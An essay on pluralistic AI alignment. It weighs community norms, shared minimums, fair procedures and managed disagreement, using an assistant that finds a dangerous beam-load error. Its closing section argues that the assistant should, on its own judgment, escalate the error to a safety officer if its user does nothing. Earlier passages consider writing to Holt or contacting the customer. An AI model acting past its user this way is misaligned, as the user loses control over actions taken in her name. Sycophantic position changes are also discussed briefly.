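
Surveys record what people think before they have heard anyone else's arguments. Deliberation gives them a chance to change their minds, but it takes time, and few people can attend many meetings. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could attend in people's place. Each of 746 people tried three procedures for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone.

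Most people preferred to take part themselves. The agents came second, closing 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part, so an agent may keep defending an opinion that the person it represents would have dropped after hearing the discussion. The other participants were simulated in all three procedures, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a discussion among real people.

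Some agents also got more than others for the people they represented. In 5,947 discussions between agents acting for simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later and using Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the four other models also helped. If a care home's residents sent agents to settle the mealtimes, the outcome could depend on whose family had chosen the pushiest agent. The home could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but residents could still tell their agents not to compromise.

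### Survey answers that justify bribery

Agarwal and colleagues kept answers that many people would find objectionable. If a respondent strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains advice defending that view. The researchers say they did not want to impose their own values on the dataset, and they leave the decision about how to handle controversial values to others who work on alignment.

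There is a good case for keeping such answers in a record of what people think. Developers can filter them out later but can't restore what has been deleted, and a filter designed at an American university might bring back the Western bias that the dataset was meant to correct. But PLURAL also turns each person's survey answer into five persuasive pieces of advice, because the researchers told the language model to take sides, make a strong argument and then expand it into a convincing reply. The respondent never said that an AI should give such advice to other people, and the Americans who wrote rules for a chatbot mostly wanted it to be impartial. Labelling the triplets from sensitive questions would keep the record complete and warn developers before they trained on it.

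What a model learns from these triplets depends on how common each view is. If 5 of a country's 100 respondents justified bribery, 25 triplets would defend it and up to 475 would oppose it, so the national model would probably learn to oppose it. If 60 favoured men over women for jobs, most of the triplets on that question would argue for discrimination. Surveys cannot settle the moral question of whether a model should learn an unjust view because most people hold it.

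Training on PLURAL hardly changed how closely the models matched their countries on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change. If so, the company that made the model had already determined how it would respond on gender equality before it was trained on the survey data.

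## The dispute over which communities' values count

A survey of how many people in a country approve of discrimination at work doesn't settle whether an AI assistant should go along with them. Writers disagree about whether an assistant should follow the values of the community it works in, keep to a minimum set of values that all communities share, or obey principles chosen by a fair procedure. Others expect disagreement to last and would rather build institutions to manage it.

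Suppose a firm installs ceiling hoists for people who can't get out of bed unaided. Juniors there don't contradict seniors, and one who did last year got no interesting work for months. Dana, a junior, asks an AI assistant to tidy the drawings for a job planned by Holt, a senior engineer. The assistant notices that Holt has misread the strength of a beam, which can safely carry only 150 kilograms. The hoist with the customer in it weighs 190, so it could fall and injure the customer. The assistant could finish the drawings and keep quiet, tell Dana, write to Holt or somebody else at the firm, or contact the customer.

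### From what people do to what an assistant ought to do

Workplaces differ over whether juniors may correct seniors. A workplace's custom doesn't by itself establish that an assistant should follow it because, as the philosopher David Hume observed, facts alone never entail a claim about what ought to happen. Getting from "juniors here keep quiet" to "the assistant ought to keep quiet too" requires another premise, such as "an assistant ought to follow the norms of its workplace".

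*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to machine learning. People's choices, rankings and corrections are facts about what they did, so collecting more of them can't supply the missing premise about what people ought to do. A thousand more meetings in which no junior spoke up would give the assistant stronger evidence of the firm's norm, but no more reason to obey it.

The missing premise is itself a universal rule, because it applies to every assistant. Somebody who thinks that no moral rule holds across cultures can't consistently rely on it. An assistant also can't follow it without contradiction when two communities are involved and their values conflict. In this case, the hoist will hang in the home of the customer's family, who may believe that anyone who spots a danger must speak up.

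A designer might reply that they can assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in the details. *The Specification Trap* objects that this only moves the gap between facts and values into the assumption. That is true, but every position in this dispute needs such an assumption, and stating it at least lets people argue about it.

Some local norms don't deserve obedience, but that doesn't justify imposing a single code on everyone. One firm might protect its customers by letting anybody speak up in meetings, and another by having juniors take their concerns to a second senior in private. Neither needs to adopt the other's practice. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everybody else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building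 that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed, which Gabriel warns could lead to domination.

### Following the community

An AI can have good reasons to follow a community's moral beliefs even without assuming that they are true. Gabriel points out that shared values help people cooperate, and that an AI that followed them would often be harder to use maliciously. People would also live under principles they had endorsed. For example, critics of American software that recommends who should get parole have judged it by their own justice system's ideas of fairness.

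Communities also know things that outsiders don't. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of how language models give personal advice, argues that a model aligned with the averaged norms of the internet misses the wisdom of particular communities, including their sense of when someone needs to be told to act. At the hoist firm, everybody may know that a junior can ask a senior to "walk me through" a calculation, and that seniors often find their own mistakes this way. An assistant that knew this custom could help Dana write a question that worked, whereas one that knew only general manners might draft a blunt correction that Holt would ignore.

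But if the firm has no such custom, following the community means keeping quiet. Gabriel thinks local principles aren't enough, partly because some societies widely support oppressive or dangerous practices. He says that letting whoever governs a territory decide how AI is used there would be "a naive form of cultural relativism". Even decent communities conflict because they disagree about what is right. AI may also be hard to divide by country, just as the internet has kept many of the same protocols everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it.

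A defender of local norms could reply that a norm counts only if it has the right kind of support from the people who live under it. The rule of silence might fail this test, since nobody asked the juniors. But asking them might not be enough. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have always had little may come to want less. After five years at the firm, Dana may sincerely say that juniors shouldn't check beams. Even sincere support from the staff doesn't include the customer, who bears the risk.

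### A minimum with variation above it

Human rights are an obvious candidate for a shared minimum. Gabriel suggests that they might have what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred, and another because these rights promote welfare. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Nearly all of these traditions would condemn, for example, suspending a person from a beam known to be too weak.

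Broad agreement across cultures matters because a widely accepted rule can bind people without imposing a foreign morality on most of them. But that agreement doesn't make the rule right, any more than one firm's following it would. Slavery, for example, would have been wrong even if every society had accepted it.

People can also agree on a principle but interpret it differently. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness and responsibility, but interpretations of them varied. Holt and Dana could both sign a code that called for responsibility, even if Holt took it to mean trusting the person in charge and Dana took it to mean speaking up. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

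Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, look for a minimum standard that doesn't depend on agreement. They want AI to aim at competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt its manners and its legitimate trade-offs to local people. They worry that popular values often lead societies to fail. Where bribery is a normal way to get things done, an assistant that followed local preferences would help people manage bribes and so help sustain the corruption.

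Kazeev and Phan think developers can check each part of this minimum against something other than people's approval, such as how well a model's forecasts turn out. The assistant's claim about the beam passes such a test, because the beam will hold 150 kilograms whatever the staff think of juniors. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty also rules out strategic omissions, so the assistant couldn't return the drawings without mentioning the error, though it could still adapt its wording to the firm.

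*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a similar design with two layers. The universal layer learns from moral theories and from cases where following a theory or principle has indefensible results. The local layer learns how a community weighs competing considerations, but only within the limits the universal layer sets. The assistant could learn how much this firm cares about a senior's dignity without letting dignity outweigh a customer's life.

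Critics object that any such minimum will include its authors' own customs. Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between the detailed, "thick" morality of a particular culture and "thin" principles that supposedly hold everywhere. They argue that people can't easily tell which of their convictions other cultures share, because breaking a local rule feels just as wrong as breaking a shared one. The ban on strategic omissions could be an example, since a community that prizes tact might regard some omissions as kind.

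Kazeev and Phan reply that the external checks determine what counts as more honest or more accurate, and that only the strictness varies with what a society will tolerate. For example, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. Their reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness. Researchers can measure whether officials apply a law predictably, but a predictable law may still be unjust, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. That seems a good reason to keep the minimum short, but not to drop it.

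But a short minimum may demand too little. Once the assistant has told Dana about the beam, it has been honest, accurate and useful to her, and none of these limits clearly requires it to do more for the customer. Gabriel describes the same difficulty with human rights. The widely supported duties not to harm people give little guidance, and the duties to help them, which give more, have less support.

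### A fair procedure among people who disagree

Gabriel recommends looking for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true moral theory. One method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Nobody behind the veil knows whether they will be Holt, Dana or the customer in the hoist. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might favour principles that give priority to the worst off. They would presumably require the assistant to report the beam, since a fall is much worse than embarrassment, but let a person decide whether to cancel the job. They might also choose different rules for an assistant that Dana owns and one that the firm provides.

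Another method is to combine people's actual opinions. Suppose the staff vote on what an assistant should do when it finds a senior's mistake. The firm has equal numbers of juniors, managers and seniors, who rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | Tell the senior | Tell a manager | Keep quiet |
| Managers | Tell a manager | Keep quiet | Tell the senior |
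| Seniors | Keep quiet | Tell the senior | Tell a manager |

Two thirds prefer telling the senior to telling a manager, two thirds prefer telling a manager to keeping quiet, and two thirds prefer keeping quiet to telling the senior. Whichever option the firm chooses, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking violates at least one very mild requirement. The vote also leaves out the customer.

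Gabriel puts more weight on people like the customer in a later paper with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that somebody must be able to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects, and that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes. Being helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough on this view, partly because these aims don't settle what to do when several people have competing claims. It is hard to think of a justification for silence that the customer could accept.

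Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may endorse those same values when they negotiate. If the whole town defers to seniority, a panel of its residents might decide that the assistant should keep quiet. A supporter of fair procedures could answer that a process that gave so little weight to the customer's safety wasn't fair. But this answer depends on Gabriel's starting point that people are free and equal, and Holt may think that thirty years' experience entitles him to a bigger say.

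A fair procedure isn't neutral, because it assumes that people have equal standing. But that is a much smaller commitment than a complete moral code, and it is easier to defend to the people who bear the risks. Time is a greater practical difficulty, since a fair process takes months and an installation may be only days away. The process can produce a rule for such cases, but someone has to run it before they arise.

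### Managing disagreement without expecting it to end

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. An example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They set out to build an approach to AI safety that doesn't assume convergence.

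Their main evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Societies function anyway, because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people with incompatible values live together. Many people only behave as if they agree. In the United States, for instance, the federal government imposed school desegregation on people who still opposed it.

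Leibo and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more information about their surroundings and letting communities customise them within limits set by the wider society. The systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. At the hoist firm, the assistant would follow the local etiquette when drafting Dana's message, but a building inspector would also have a say, and the company that made the underlying model could build in a rule about danger to life.

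A big practical advantage of this approach is that Holt doesn't need to change his mind about juniors. He only has to accept that every hoist must pass a safety check, much as he accepts speed limits he thinks are too low. The firm could introduce the check this week, whereas changing its seniors' values might take a generation.

A community may consider terrible things appropriate, an objection that Leibo and colleagues raised themselves in 2024. They noted that people once considered slavery appropriate, and cited research showing that women in their own culture do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. In the 2025 paper, they answer the charge of relativism by distinguishing the content of norms, which varies, from the ways societies learn, adapt and settle conflicts, which researchers can study and strengthen anywhere. They would defend a ban on war crimes on practical grounds,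 because it helps different groups coexist, without claiming that it is a timeless truth.

But that makes peaceful coexistence a value that applies to everyone, and it may be too low a standard. The hoist firm is stable, and one injured customer won't destabilise society. If stability is the aim, groups that can cause trouble are likely to get more attention than people who can't. One aim in the 2024 paper is to keep those who lose out from decisions about AI engaged in society, but people can stay engaged and still be treated unfairly year after year.

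The 2025 paper also discusses norms that affect outsiders. For example, a religious baker might refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Leibo and colleagues think that a healthy society must often manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. The couple at least know about the refusal, so they can complain, sue or go to another baker. The hoist customer doesn't know that the firm's manners have put him in danger, so he can't negotiate until somebody tells him.

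In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo and colleagues also treat rationality as a norm that differs between communities and between academic disciplines. At the hoist firm, "Holt signed it off" may be enough to end an argument. Knowing this, an assistant might present its finding as a query about the manufacturer's load table, which Holt respects. But the beam's strength doesn't depend on how people at the firm reason. The 2025 paper accepts that better information can resolve some disagreements, and the one about the beam should be among them.

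### What gets lost when somebody records a community's values

Most of these approaches rely on somebody to describe what a community values. In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) objects that the description may impose an outsider's categories. Schmer-Galunder compares today's AI researchers with the anthropologists of 1920, who sorted peoples into categories that suited colonial administrators and that the peoples themselves had not chosen.

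Schmer-Galunder contrasts this with "thick description", which includes what an action means to the people involved. A camera records the same movement of an eyelid whether somebody has winked, twitched or mocked someone else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums on birds that were likely to lose. The bets were about loyalty and saving face, so they looked irrational to anyone who thought the men were trying to win money.

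At the hoist firm, a program that analysed the minutes might record "deference: high" because juniors never contradict seniors in meetings. The juniors may be afraid, or they may understand that seniors take all the blame if something goes wrong. They could also be waiting for a better time to speak. Schmer-Galunder cites Marcel Mauss's work on gifts, in which repaying a gift at once turns it into a transaction. Similarly, a correction that would be an insult during the meeting might be a courtesy an hour later. An assistant that tried to maximise deference would never correct a senior, even after the meeting, and so would be more submissive than any of the juniors.

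Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have authority over what their practices mean. This leaves open which members would have it, since Holt might explain the silence as respect and Dana as fear. A thick description also takes one to three years of fieldwork, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical. The objection is strong against giving the firm a deference score but weak against checking the beam, because Schmer-Galunder accepts that optimisation works well where "better" is unambiguous.

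Even a good description goes out of date. Deference may have made sense at the firm when only seniors could calculate loads, but now any junior can check a beam with software. An assistant trained on the firm's old emails would keep drafting deferential ones, and new juniors would rarely see a colleague disagree. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of lock-in. In their model, an assistant that closes a tenth of the gap to its user's values at each step stays ten steps behind if those values keep changing at a steady rate.

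The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if their shared values no longer suit the circumstances. A firm that likes its deferential assistant may therefore keep relying on it while the accidents increase. The researchers also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. Holding Dana to the values she has at 23 might keep her from having such an experience.

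Norms can also change for the worse. In the model, the best values are by definition those that fit present conditions, so it can't show that adapting is morally right, and Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social processes is sometimes morally necessary. If the firm began to forbid even private questions, a fully up-to-date assistant would help silence Dana sooner than an outdated one. Developers should be able to revise what an assistant has learned, but they shouldn't make it follow every change in norms.

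### Who counts, and who may speak for them

What the assistant should do depends heavily on who counts as the community.

| Community | Who might speak for it | What the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| The staff | The managing director, who is also a senior | Keep quiet |
| The junior | Dana | Tell her and let her decide |
| The customer | The customer or his family, who don't know about the error | Make sure that somebody stops the installation |
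| The wider public | Lawmakers, courts and building inspectors | Follow the safety rules, and report the danger if they require it |

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, argue that choosing whose views to represent is a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics. They also point out that some people have more power than others to define what counts as acceptable. If the hoist firm surveyed its staff about "how we do things here", they might mostly repeat the seniors' account.

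One proposal is to give an AI agent an explicit role that sets out its duties, its authority, and when it should defer, challenge someone, or escalate. Dana's assistant might defer on who speaks first in meetings, challenge any error it finds, and escalate when somebody could get hurt. The firm shouldn't write this role alone, since the people who could get hurt don't work there. Under the Knight First Amendment Institute's agenda, new public institutions would make such decisions.

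It helps to ask who bears the consequences of a norm. Juniors who keep quiet about the layout of a drawing give up only their own say, perhaps happily, but they can't give up the customer's safety on his behalf. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people have authorised from goals that others impose on them. Dana can authorise her assistant to be tactful, or even to stop commenting on Holt's style, but the customer never authorised anyone to risk his safety by hanging him from a weak beam.

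### What dissenters are owed

Dana may privately disagree with the rule of silence, and an assistant that treated the staff as one community would overlook this. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which trains models to generate cultural norms to guide advice, warns against treating a common practice as an obligation. It recommends that users be able to explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it. The assistant could tell Dana that juniors at her workplace usually keep quiet, that this is a custom and not a law, and that it will help her whatever she decides. It could do the same for a quiet newcomer at a firm where everybody argues.

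Dissenters also need protection from help they didn't ask for. If the assistant wrote to Holt in Dana's name without asking, she would face months of dull work because of its decision. But if she says that Holt must be right, the assistant shouldn't suddenly agree, because she has given no reason to think that the beam is stronger. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that users should be able to tell whether a system has changed its position for a reason or only to please them.

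The hardest case is the one in which Dana knows about the beam and decides to do nothing, because respecting her choice conflicts with protecting the customer. The assistant may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose it checks 1,000 plans, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, it will raise about 29 alarms, of which about 20 are false. Contacting the customer every time would needlessly frighten about 20 people and soon teach everyone to ignore the warnings.

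A person with the authority to pause an installation could check 29 beams in a few days. So it seems best for the assistant to tell Dana first and, if she does nothing, to send the calculation to a safety officer without naming her. Dana should know this before she uploads her first drawing. If the safety officer is also a junior who may not contradict Holt, the firm will need somebody from outside.
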